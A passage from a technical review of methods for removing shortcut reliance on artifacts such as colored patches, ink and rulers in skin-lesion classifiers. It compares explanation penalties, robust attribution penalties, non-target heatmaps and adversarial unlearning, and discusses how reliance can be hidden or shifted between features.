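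However, the theorem shows only that a network that hides the reliance exists, not that training with a penalty will produce one. Anders and colleagues found theirs by deliberately preserving the original outputs. A network that ignores patches can also satisfy both terms of a correction, and training might reach that network first. There is some evidence that networks evade penalties on concept directions. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), networks rebuilt the shortcut at right angles to the penalized direction.

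Anders and colleagues also propose a defense that keeps only the part of the gradient that points along realistic directions. In the loan example, this gives (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both sets of weights, so the discrimination is visible again. For images, the auditor first has to estimate the realistic directions, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

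### Testing a penalty with a different heatmap

If a penalty only hides reliance, the heatmap it penalizes should improve much more than heatmaps that played no part in training. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, provide the data to check this. They applied six corrections to VGG16 networks trained on ISIC 2019 and examined each network with three kinds of heatmap:

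- **Input gradients**, which RRR penalizes.
- **Grad-CAM**, which combines the activations of a late layer according to their effect on the output.
- **LIME**, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. This makes it the most similar to an insertion test.

They measured importance on the patches with a "wrong reason" score:

score = patch pixels with importance above a threshold / all patch pixels.

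Before counting, they set negative values to zero and rescaled the heatmap to run from 0 to 1. The threshold can be the average importance over the whole test set. A score of 33% means that a third of the patch's pixels exceed the threshold, not that the patch receives a third of the total attribution. The score doesn't depend on how far those pixels exceed the threshold. It would usually be above zero even if importance were no higher in the patch than elsewhere.

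The table shows average scores over five runs, in percent. It leaves out a variant of RRR that trained unstably.

| Correction | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Penalty on input gradients (RRR) | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| CDEP | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |
| Reward for Grad-CAM importance on the lesion (HINT) | 31.1 | 22.0 | 60.9 |
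| Extra copies of images with altered patches | 32.7 | 36.6 | 61.5 |

RRR halved the score for the heatmap it penalized but lowered LIME's by only 7%, as one would expect if RRR mostly hid the reliance. CDEP nearly eliminated the patches from the Grad-CAM heatmaps, but LIME's score rose slightly. An auditor using only Grad-CAM would therefore have approved CDEP, though they would have rejected it using only LIME. Penalizing Grad-CAM gave the most encouraging result, because all three scores fell, including LIME's by 45%.

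A high LIME score alone does not prove that a network relies on patches. Friedrich and colleagues also trained networks on images of digits and clothing with gray squares in the corners, whose shade revealed the correct label. The squares in the test images had random shades, so relying on them would lower accuracy. RRR raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8% for digits and from 58.3% to 89.4% for clothing, the level of networks trained without squares. LIME's scores fell only by about half (46% and 52%), to 32.1 and 27.4, even though RRR had removed the reliance. On skin images, the Grad-CAM penalty lowered LIME's score by close to half and RRR did not, but removing reliance could lower the score by a different amount there.

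The same experiments show that a heatmap score can move in the wrong direction. On clothing, HINT lowered the Grad-CAM score from 34.8 to 27.8 (lower is better), but accuracy stayed at 58%, which confirms a modest case of hiding. On digits, HINT raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%, but the Grad-CAM score also rose, from 38.7 to 46.8, so the heatmap seemed to get worse as the network improved.

Friedrich and colleagues also gave the corrections meaningless masks, which covered neither the square nor the digit. A correction that works by telling the network what to ignore should then have little effect. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

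| Correction | Digits, correct masks | Digits, meaningless masks | Clothing, correct masks | Clothing, meaningless masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +1.4 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +12.2 |

RRR needed the correct masks, but CDEP worked almost as well on digits without them. CDEP's penalty may constrain the network in some general way that happens to reduce reliance on the squares. The same effect could explain CDEP's small improvement on skin images, and training another network with misplaced patch masks would help test this.

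### What the skin test images can show

No correction in Friedrich and colleagues' study raised accuracy on the main skin test set above the uncorrected network's 88.4%. The team had removed all images with patches from that test set, so no patch could mislead a network that relied on them, and the lack of improvement does not show that the corrections failed. The result shows only that most of the corrections did little harm to the diagnosis of patch-free lesions.

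A second test set contained benign images with patches. The malignant images were the same in both sets, so any difference in accuracy comes from the benign images.

| Correction | Accuracy, benign images without patches | Accuracy, benign images with patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 93.0 | 4.6 |
| RRR | 88.1 | 94.2 | 6.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 88.4 | 92.3 | 3.9 |
| CDEP | 87.9 | 92.3 | 4.4 |
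| HINT | 87.7 | 92.8 | 5.1 |
| Altered copies | 87.5 | 92.6 | 5.1 |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the networks still use the patches to some extent, because accuracy was higher on images with patches. The gap could also arise because lesions with patches are easier to classify, as the results of Rieger and colleagues suggest. Comparing the gap across networks avoids part of this problem, because every network saw the same images. RRR's gap grew by 1.5 points even though its gradient score had halved. The Grad-CAM penalty narrowed the gap by only 0.7 points, which could be chance, since most of the accuracies varied by 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs.

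These small changes do not rule out a large change in reliance, because even Nauta and colleagues' patch-reliant classifier usually recognized benign lesions without their patches. Neither test set contains a melanoma with a patch, so the Grad-CAM penalty could have prevented many missed cancers, or none, without changing these numbers much. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* describes how to fill this gap by blending five patches, none of them from the training or test data, into each melanoma image.

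### Penalties that are harder to satisfy by hiding

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, try to prevent hiding by strengthening the penalty. RRR penalizes the gradient at the training image itself. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), penalizes the largest gradient it can find after small changes to the artifact's pixels:

penalty = max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖ over all changes ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε.

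The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so the mask m limits both the changes and the penalty to the artifact. In the earlier example with the slope −12r(1 − r), RRR's penalty was zero for an image with a patch, where r = 1. With ε = 0.2, R4 also covers values of r down to almost 0.8, where the slope is close to −1.92, so its penalty is not zero.

This connects the heatmap to the prediction. If the gradient on the artifact's pixels is at most δ throughout the neighborhood, then a change of size ε to those pixels can change the output by at most δ · ε. But this bound holds only within the neighborhood. A network's output could be flat between r = 0.8 and r = 1 but steep below 0.8, in which case erasing the patch would still change the diagnosis. To rule this out, ε would have to be as large as the difference between a patch and skin.

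Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random changes and keeps the worst, while Adv-R4 searches for a bad change step by step. Both can miss the worst case. Cert-R4 calculates the range of values that each step in the network could produce, which gives a guaranteed upper limit on the gradient, though that limit may be much too high.

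The tests used ISIC images with real patches and DecoyDERM, a set of dermoscopic images with added colored squares. The square's color matched the diagnosis in training but was random in testing. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over groups and for the worst group. The "output penalty" comes from *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* and limits how much the output itself can change when the artifact's pixels change.

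| Correction | ISIC, average | ISIC, worst group | DecoyDERM, average | DecoyDERM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 51.7 | 50.3 | 48.4 |
| RRR | 72.5 | 63.0 | 68.4 | 68.3 |
| Output penalty and RRR | 83.3 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 69.5 |
| Adv-R4 | 85.7 | 66.7 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| Cert-R4 | 85.4 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.1 |

The DecoyDERM results are good evidence that penalties can change predictions on skin images. The uncorrected network did no better than guessing once the squares became uninformative, and Cert-R4 raised its accuracy to 78.2%. Even RRR reached 68.4%, so it did more than hide the reliance. The squares were easy to penalize, though, because they were always in a corner and the masks were exact.

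The ISIC results are harder to interpret. The groups again include no melanomas with patches, and the improvement does not seem to come from steadier gradients. Ghitu and colleagues calculated that the gradient on the patch could vary nearby by up to 0.42 for the uncorrected network and 1.39 for Rand-R4, which had the best accuracy. RRR had by far the steadiest gradients, at 0.002, but the lowest average accuracy. Ghitu and colleagues explain that the RRR network had become insensitive to the whole image, including the lesion.

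Part of the benefit of penalizing explanations may come from weight decay, a standard loss term that keeps all of a network's weights small. In an experiment with digits, Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training images that had masks. This barely affected accuracy for RRR and several other methods, but changing the weight decay affected it a lot. Cert-R4 did depend on having masks, and it worked on the digits without any weight decay.

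Cert-R4 may be hard to use on the networks common in dermatology. Its accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, and the upper limits it calculates become less useful as networks grow. Their ISIC network had only three convolutional layers, compared with 13 in VGG16. They also tested ResNet-18 on everyday photographs, and report results for Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 but not Cert-R4.

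## Can a classifier still use the absence of an artifact?

If every patch in the training images is next to a benign lesion, a missing patch is a sign of melanoma. A classifier can learn this, and a heatmap of a melanoma cannot highlight a patch that isn't there. *What is Missing?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on skin images. An ordinary explanation penalty cut the patch's share of the heatmap from 40% to 8%, yet the corrected network detected 88% of malignant lesions that had no patch and 17% of those that had one.

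### Encoded absence

In the paper's terms, a neuron or output score encodes the absence of a feature if adding that feature to the image, with everything else unchanged, lowers its value. Something else, such as another feature or a constant term, has to raise the value first.

Consider a toy network with one score for each diagnosis. Let e be the evidence for melanoma in the lesion, and let r be 1 if the image has a patch and 0 if it doesn't. The network could use the patch in two ways:

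| Version | Benign score z_b | Malignant score z_m |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 2r | e |
| B | 2 | e − 2r |

The patch raises the benign score in version A and lowers the malignant score in version B, so version B's malignant score encodes the patch's absence. For a melanoma with e = 3, both versions give a malignancy probability of 0.73 without a patch and 0.27 with one. The probabilities match for every other image too, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, z_m − z_b, which is e − 2 − 2r in both versions.

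On a benign image with a patch, a heatmap of the benign score highlights the patch in version A but not in version B, where the patch has no effect on that score. A penalty on the benign score's heatmap therefore affects only version A. The malignant training images don't help, because they contain no patches to penalize.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function of the image to every score can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing any probability. Here, adding −2r to both scores turns version A into version B.

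Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to a VGG19 network trained on everyday photographs by adding 10 times the total activation in the upper left corner of a late layer to every score. Heatmaps of the scores then highlighted the upper left corner whatever the photograph showed, while heatmaps of the probabilities stayed the same. They also showed that the prediction error has no gradient with respect to the added term, so further training would not correct it. If a developer penalizes only the benign score's heatmap, the penalty is the only part of the loss that differs between version A and version B, and it is lower for B.

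Networks can also learn encoded absences when trained without a penalty. *What is Missing?* describes a tiny network trained to recognize whether an image contained a green pixel. Red and blue pixels raised its score for "no green pixel", and a green pixel lowered it. An ordinary heatmap of that score highlighted only the red and blue pixels.

The evidence from large networks is more mixed. For each photograph that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, the researchers found the most important channel in a late layer and pasted in eight image fragments that strongly lowered its activation. This changed 84% of the predictions, compared with 8% for random fragments. Because the fragments could also contain evidence for other classes, the researchers then prevented them from raising any activation. The fragments now changed only 8.2% of predictions, compared with 3.5% for random fragments, so absences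 had an effect but accounted for a small part of the original one.

### The experiment on skin images

An auditor can detect the patch in version B by making a heatmap of the malignant score for a benign image. The researchers call this non-target attribution, because the score is for a diagnosis other than the correct one. The patch gets a negative value, which means it lowers the malignant score.

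They tested the idea as follows:

1. They took equal numbers of benign and malignant images from the ISIC 2020 dataset, with 1,168 images for training and 524 for evaluation.
2. They added a colored patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.
3. They trained networks with no penalty, with a penalty on the correct diagnosis's heatmap, and with a penalty on both heatmaps. They repeated each version five times.
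4. They tested the networks with patches on the benign images only, on the malignant images only, and on no images.

Because they added the patches themselves, they could also test malignant lesions with patches, which the original ISIC images lack.

The two penalties were

one heatmap: 2λR_b

both heatmaps: λ(R_b + R_m),

where R_b and R_m are the average absolute importance of the patch's pixels for the benign and malignant scores. The factor of 2 compensates for the missing second term. Since only benign images had patches, the correct diagnosis was benign whenever the penalty had any effect.

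The heatmaps used integrated gradients, which add up a pixel's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. This normally takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, reduced it to one by removing the constant terms from every layer. Multiplying all the pixel values by some positive number then multiplies each score by the same number, and the importance of pixel i simplifies to

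R_i = xᵢ · ∂z/∂xᵢ.

The skin experiment used a network of this type, called X-ResNet-50. The formula always gives a pixel with a value of 0 an importance of 0. Unless the developer rescales the images first, 0 means black, so this penalty could miss dark corners entirely.

The table shows the average percentage of images that each network classified correctly. The last row shows a clean reference model, a network of the same design trained without patches.

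| Penalty | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 4 | 99 | 0 | 51 |
| Benign score's heatmap | 96 | 66 | 88 | 17 | 77 |
| Both scores' heatmaps | 91 | 74 | 88 | 43 | 81 |
| None, trained without patches | Not reported | 84 | 77 | Not reported | 81 |

Without a penalty, the network relied almost entirely on the patch. It classified nearly every lesion without a patch as malignant and nearly every lesion with one as benign.

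The ordinary penalty removed some of the classifier's reliance on the patch and hid some of it. It improved two common measures, cutting the patch's share of the heatmap from 40% to 8% and raising average accuracy on images without patches from 51% to 77%. Adding a patch to benign images now raised accuracy by 30 points, compared with 96 before the correction. But adding one to malignant images still lowered accuracy by 71 points, compared with 99 before. The effect on malignant lesions had fallen by less than a third, while the heatmap share had fallen by four-fifths.

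The non-target heatmaps showed that the network with the ordinary penalty still relied on the patch, which lowered the malignant score. Penalizing both heatmaps raised accuracy on malignant lesions with patches from 17% to 43%, far more than the variation of 5 or 6 points between runs.

The researchers also checked that negative values in a heatmap reflect encoded absence. When they added patches to malignant images, the average malignant score fell from −0.06 to −0.73, and negative importance in the heatmaps rose from 927 to 1,469. Because negative importance was already 927 without any patches, an auditor should not treat every negative region as a sign of encoded absence.

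### Does penalizing both heatmaps remove the reliance?

The researchers conclude that their strategy "successfully removes the bias", mainly because the network with both penalties matched the clean reference model on images without patches, at 81%. But a patch still lowered the network's accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%.

Some of that loss may come from the classifier's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from the shortcut, as with Nauta and colleagues' retrained classifier, because the training data contained no malignant lesions with patches. The clean reference model might also lose accuracy on images with patches, but the researchers don't report those results. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* does make this kind of comparison, between networks trained with and without the bias.

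Unfamiliarity does not explain the results on benign lesions well, though, because every benign training image had a patch. The network with both penalties still classified 91% of benign lesions correctly with a patch and 74% without one, so it had apparently kept some of the learned association.

The clean reference model and the network with both penalties each averaged 81%, but they made different mistakes. The clean model was more accurate on benign lesions (84%, compared with 74%), while the corrected network was more accurate on malignant ones (88%, compared with 77%). Half of the test images were malignant, so these figures imply that the clean model called about 47% of the patch-free images malignant and the corrected network about 57%. A network that still treated a missing patch as a sign of melanoma would tend to call more of these images malignant. The evidence is modest because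 some of these accuracies varied by 6 or 7 points between runs.

The way the researchers chose the penalty strength also weakens the patch-free average as evidence. They tried strengths from 1 to 10,000 and chose the one that gave the best accuracy on unbiased data. This favors networks that do well on images without patches, whether or not patches still affect their predictions when present.

The heatmap was also a poor guide to the network's reliance on patches. On malignant images with patches, the patch's share of the heatmap was only 8% in the network with both penalties, even though the patch made the network miss about half of the lesions it would otherwise have detected. A patch can change the diagnosis without dominating the heatmap if the two scores are close together.

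Still, the second heatmap helped. Both corrected networks learned from the same images, so unfamiliar patches cannot easily explain why one lost 71 points and the other lost 45.

### Other ways to cover both scores

Penalizing both heatmaps roughly doubled the computing cost of the experiment, and the cost grows with the number of diagnoses. A developer could instead penalize a quantity that depends on the difference between the scores. The original version of RRR already did this. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalized the gradient of the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes. With two diagnoses, the gradient is

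∇(log P_m + log P_b) = (P_b − P_m) · ∇(z_m − z_b),

where P_m and P_b are the probabilities of malignant and benign. Versions A and B of the toy network have the same score difference, so they get the same penalty, and moving the patch's effect from one score to the other no longer helps.

Using only the log-probability of the correct diagnosis would also treat A and B alike, but the penalty would be weak on images that the network classifies confidently. For a benign lesion with e = 1 and a patch, the score difference is −3, so P_m is about 0.05. The patch's gradient is about 0.09 for log P_b alone and −1.8 for the sum. The sum has a weakness too, because its gradient is zero when the two probabilities are equal, which is where a small change most easily alters the diagnosis.

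Ross and colleagues chose the sum because it gave slightly more stable results, and they did not test penalties on the probabilities of specific classes. *What is Missing?* notes the similarity to its own method but does not include the original RRR in the skin experiment, so it is unclear which method would work better there.

The same issue affects tests that change the image. An insertion test that recorded only the benign score would show no effect in version B. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy as well when deleting pixels. The difference z_m − z_b would also reveal the effect.

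### A weaker bias and a vision transformer

The researchers repeated the experiment with the bias present in only 50% of the training samples, and again with a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a set of small squares. They report averages over the two diagnoses for these tests. The reversed test set has patches on the malignant images only.

The last column estimates the loss on malignant images by doubling the difference between the two averages. Benign images have no patches in either test set, so any difference comes from the malignant images. Rounding could shift each estimate by about 2 points.

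| Experiment | Penalty | Average without patches (%) | Average, reversed test set (%) | Estimated loss on malignant lesions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker bias | None | 82 | 41 | 82 |
| Weaker bias | Benign score's heatmap | 83 | 46 | 74 |
| Weaker bias | Both scores' heatmaps | 83 | 64 | 38 |
| ViT | None | 62 | 16 | 92 |
| ViT | Benign score's heatmap | 71 | 56 | 30 |
| ViT | Both scores' heatmaps | 74 | 60 | 28 |

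The weaker bias is closer to the real ISIC collection, where about half of the benign images have patches. With this bias, the ordinary penalty barely reduced the effect of a patch on predictions for malignant lesions, while the penalty on both heatmaps cut it by more than half.

On patch-free images, the uncorrected network scored 82%, slightly above the clean reference model's 81% in the main experiment. The comparison showed no bias, but adding a patch to the malignant images would have made the network miss most of the lesions it had detected.

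The ViT results provide much less support for penalizing the second heatmap. The ordinary penalty alone reduced the estimated loss from 92 points to 30, and penalizing both heatmaps reduced it only to 28, a difference that rounding could explain. Average accuracy rose by 3 points without patches and by 4 on the reversed set, so the second penalty seems to have made the ViT slightly more accurate but not noticeably less sensitive to patches.

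## Does reliance move to other features?

After a correction for colored patches, a classifier may start to rely on rulers, dark corners or traces of the camera model instead. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to rely on unknown ones, and that the usual evaluation checks only the known ones.

However, more errors on images with misleading rulers do not prove that reliance has moved to rulers. The classifier may use rulers as much as before but no longer use the patches, which used to outweigh them. The two cases produce similar errors, but an auditor can tell them apart because they change the logit differently.

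### Losing a counterweight

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the second case with a simple model. Each image has a few features, one for the lesion and one for each artifact, and each feature points to the correct diagnosis with a fixed probability u. The two diagnoses are equally common, and the features are independent among images with the same diagnosis.

By Bayes' rule, a feature that is right in 90% of the training images multiplies the odds of the diagnosis it points to by 0.90/0.10 = 9. On the logit scale, it adds or subtracts log 9 = 2.20. Alavi calls this amount the feature's salience:

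s = log(u / (1 − u)).

With enough training images, logistic regression learns exactly these amounts. The margin of an image is the total salience of the features that point to the correct diagnosis minus the total salience of those that point to the wrong one. The classifier is right if the margin is above 0.

Suppose the saliences are 1.74 for the lesion, 2.20 for the patch and 1.99 for the ruler, which means these features are right in about 85%, 90% and 88% of the training images. An artifact's absence also counts as evidence, so the patch feature is right when a melanoma has no patch. To correct for patches, the developer adds or erases them at random in every training image, so that the patch feature is right only half the time. Its salience falls to log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The other saliences do not depend on the patches, so they stay the same.

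The table shows the margins for images in which the lesion points to the correct diagnosis. The second column gives each group's share of such images in the original training data.

| Artifacts that mislead | Share of images | No correction | Patch corrected | Ruler corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 5.93 | 3.73 | 3.94 | 1.74 |
| Ruler only | 10.8% | 1.95 | −0.25 | 3.94 | 1.74 |
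| Patch only | 8.8% | 1.53 | 3.73 | −0.46 | 1.74 |
| Both | 1.2% | −2.45 | −0.25 | −0.46 | 1.74 |

In this example, correcting for the patch raises the error rate from 1.2% to 12%. Before the correction, the patch outweighed the ruler, so the classifier was right on images where only the ruler misleads. It now gets those images wrong. The worst group's margin improves from −2.45 to −0.25, but the classifier still gets that group wrong.

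Alavi proves that the same rule holds for any number of artifacts. Correcting an artifact makes the classifier fail on a group exactly when the artifact helped on that group and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the artifact's salience. Here the margin was 1.95 and the patch's salience was 2.20. The worst group is always the one in which every uncorrected artifact misleads the classifier, and its margin rises with each correction. Once the lesion's salience exceeds the combined salience of the uncorrected artifacts, the classifier gets every group right. If the lesion's salience were 2.1 instead of 1.74, correcting the patch alone would be enough to achieve this.

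The result of an insertion test depends on which measure the auditor reports. Switching the ruler from helpful to misleading lowers the margin by 2 × 1.99 = 3.98, both before and after the correction. But the flip rate rises from 10% before the correction to 100% after it, because before the correction the switch changed the diagnosis only when the patch was also misleading. The change in probability also grows, from 0.12 to 0.54 in images with a helpful patch.

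Reliance on the ruler has therefore increased when measured by probability, even though the ruler's weight is the same. The extra errors harm patients as much as errors from a new shortcut would. Because the logit effect is unchanged, the auditor can conclude that the classifier learned nothing new about rulers and that the same test on the original classifier would already have revealed the problem.

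### The effect in neural networks

Alavi then tested the theory on ResNet-18 networks that distinguished cats from dogs. The images had four artificial shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a color tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label in 95% of the training images. Alavi trained networks with every combination of corrections and tested them on every combination of misleading shortcuts.

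The uncorrected networks classified 99.2% of ordinary test images correctly but none of those in the worst group. Correcting all four shortcuts raised the worst group's accuracy to 70.9%. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when a correction removed a helpful shortcut but left a misleading one uncorrected. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the direction the theory predicts.

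Contrary to prediction, accuracy fell by 8.5 points after further corrections in groups where a developer had already corrected every misleading shortcut. Alavi attributes the drop to images in which the animal was hard to recognize and the helpful shortcuts had led to the right answer.

In a version with eight shortcuts, Alavi corrected only four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only uncorrected shortcuts were misleading. In three of five runs, a test based on flips found no shortcuts at all, because changing one shortcut rarely outweighed the others enough to flip the prediction. A test based on the logit found all eight.

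The effect was smaller in photographs of birds that Alavi pasted onto land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark. Correcting the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background corrected, to 85.8% with the watermark corrected, and to 98.2% with both corrected.

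*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) prompted this work by finding that mitigating one shortcut amplified reliance on others. In UrbanCars, one of the paper's datasets, the background and a nearby object both predict the type of car. The paper also proposed a method for correcting several shortcuts together.

When Alavi tested a method called Just Train Twice on UrbanCars, it closed the accuracy gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading objects to 16.4 points. The wider gap does not by itself show that the network gave the object more weight, because the gap would also widen if the network stopped using a background cue that had been offsetting the misleading object. *MiMu* (April 2025), a paper on correcting several shortcuts in transformers, described the effects of interactions between shortcuts as unknown.

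### When the weight really moves

In Alavi's model, the ruler keeps its weight because patches and rulers are independent among images with the same diagnosis. Real artifacts may not be independent, since a dermatologist who marks a lesion with ink may also be more likely to put a ruler next to it. In that case, if the classifier can no longer use the ink, the ruler becomes a partial substitute.

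The omitted-variable formula from regression gives the size of the shift. Let w_ink and w_ruler be the logit weights of a classifier that can use both. If the developer removes the ink from the training images and retrains the classifier, the ruler's weight becomes

w′_ruler = w_ruler + w_ink · cov(ink, ruler) / var(ruler),

where the covariance and the variance describe images with the same diagnosis. The fraction measures how much more ink one would expect in an image if the ruler feature were one unit higher. The formula is exact for logit weights if the features are normally distributed within each diagnosis, with the same covariances in both. It is only a rough guide for deep networks.

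Suppose w_ink is 2, w_ruler is 0.5 and the two features have equal variances:

| Correlation between ink and rulers | Ruler's weight after the correction |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 |

If the correlation is 0, the ruler's weight stays the same, as in Alavi's model. If it is 0.6, reliance shifts to the ruler (displacement), and the ruler's weight and its effect on the logit in an insertion test both more than triple. A negative correlation can reduce reliance on the ruler.

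When several features remain, the weight each one gains depends on how much it helps predict the ink. Some of that weight may go to features of the lesion. If ink tends to accompany irregular borders, for example, the classifier will give borders more weight, which is closer to what the developer wanted.

The formula assumes retraining. A correction that only suppresses a direction in the activations, such as P-ClArC without fine-tuning, cannot shift weight to other features in this way, but it can still remove a signal that was offsetting another feature's effect on the prediction.

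Khani and Liang (2021), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, also present a theoretical analysis of linear regression with more features than training examples. They show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy and affect some groups much more than others.

Penalizing large weights does not reliably solve the problem. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied models with a linear last layer that takes as input features experts know to be relevant and additional features from a pretrained network. The additional features include both real causes of the outcome and shortcuts. The developer cannot tell them apart, so the penalty has to cover all the additional features.

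Hong and colleagues proved that an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, reduces the weight on shortcuts or leaves it unchanged. It also reduces the weight on real causes. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, does not guarantee that the weight on shortcuts will fall.

Suppose rulers and irregular borders always occur together, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on the two. The L1 penalty is 1 however the classifier divides the weight, so all of it could end up on the ruler. The L2 penalty is lowest with an even split, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which leaves half of the weight on the ruler. Hong and colleagues found in experiments that information about a shortcut could also persist in features correlated with it, which an auditor would miss by checking only the shortcut's own weight.

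### Adversarial unlearning

The best-known attempts to correct several artifacts at once in skin images use adversarial unlearning. The idea is to make the artifacts undetectable in the network's activations. In a method called Learning Not to Learn (LNTL), a shared set of early layers feeds two kinds of output: a diagnosis head and one or more artifact heads. The artifact heads work like probes, but they train along with the rest of the network:

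1. The diagnosis head and the shared layers learn to predict the diagnosis.
2. Each artifact head learns to detect its artifact from the shared layers' activations.
3. The shared layers change in the direction that makes the artifact heads worse. For a learning rate η and a strength μ, their update is −η(∇L_diagnosis − μ∇L_artifact), where each L is the prediction error of a head.

The minus sign before μ reverses the usual gradient. The full method also rewards the shared layers when the artifact heads are uncertain.

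As with RR-ClArC's penalty, chance-level accuracy in the artifact heads shows only that training met its objective. The heads may be too weak to detect the remaining artifact information, and they cannot detect artifacts that nobody has labeled.

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues tested LNTL with seven heads, one for each annotated artifact. Each head was a single linear layer on top of the first two of ResNet18's four blocks, with μ = 0.3. The table shows AUC values. The last two columns use images from a teaching atlas, some taken through a dermatoscope and some with an ordinary camera.

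| Correction of ResNet18 | Reversed test set | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, ordinary camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| LNTL with seven heads | 51.4 | 76.0 | 68.2 |
| Neutral background | 62.4 | 70.5 | Not reported |

LNTL raised the AUC on the reversed test set by 6.7 points, but only to about the level of random guessing. The artifacts still canceled out most of what the network had learned about the lesions. The neutral background worked better on this test, although it slightly lowered the AUC on the atlas. Bissoto and colleagues also tried more training data, deeper artifact heads and a later attachment point in a larger network, but none of these improved the results. They concluded that current methods were not ready to solve the problem.

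Two years later, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei got much better results by correcting one artifact at a time. They strengthened the association between ink and melanoma by deleting benign training images with ink and duplicating malignant ones, and did the same for rulers in a separate dataset. They tested the networks on Winkler and colleagues' paired photographs.

They also tested two other forms of unlearning. TABE ("turning a blind eye") trains the shared layers so that the artifact head gives every answer the same probability. CLGR combines this with LNTL's reversed gradient. These are the average AUC values over six runs:

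| Correction | Without ink | With ink | Without ruler | With ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 90.2 | 99.9 | 83.1 |
| LNTL | 99.1 | 95.7 | 99.7 | 87.4 |
| TABE | 99.8 | 91.7 | 99.2 | 93.8 |
| CLGR | 99.8 | 94.9 | 99.9 | 95.8 |

With LNTL, ink lowered the AUC by 3.4 points instead of 8.8. The network became considerably more robust to ink but still relied on it. LNTL was less effective for rulers, where CLGR worked best.

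Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei criticize the 2020 study for not testing its seven heads separately, since some may have interfered with others. Their own results offer some support, because a single TABE head for the imaging instrument generalized best overall, ahead of the combinations they tried with artifact heads. However, they also had more training images (35,574, compared with 2,594 annotated ISIC images in the 2020 study), and their test lesions were so easy that the uncorrected networks scored at least 99 without artifacts. Alavi's model suggests that strong evidence from the lesion can outweigh a good deal of remaining reliance.

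Neither study measured whether reliance moved to other features. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had photographs of the same lesions with ink and with added rulers, but they report each network's response only to the artifact it was corrected for. Testing each network on the other artifact would have been a simple way to look for such a shift.

### Ignoring known artifacts without using the lesion more

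*Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, a 2022 study with some of the same researchers, replaced unlearning with Group DRO, the group-weighting method from Delzer and Bender's comparison. The researchers grouped the ISIC 2019 training images by diagnosis and by which of seven artifacts each image contained. Of the 2 × 2⁷ = 256 possible groups, more than 90 contained training images. The researchers also tested NoiseCrop, which crops each test image to the lesion and fills the remaining background with random colors.

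On the most strongly reversed test set, Group DRO raised the AUC from 58 to 68, and adding NoiseCrop raised it to 74. But NoiseCrop alone raised the uncorrected network's AUC to more than 72. That network had already learned useful lesion features, but the artifacts had been overriding them.

The uncorrected network's heatmaps often highlighted rulers in images it misclassified, while the corrected network's often highlighted the lesion. The researchers picked the published examples by hand. They also found some less frequent cases where the correction moved the highlighted area from the lesion to an artifact.

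An auditor might conclude from these results that the network now based its diagnoses on the lesion. The researchers tested this idea on four sets of images from other sources:

| Test set | Artifacts in the images | Effect of Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| PH2, dermoscopic | Dark corners like those in training | Better at every level of training bias |
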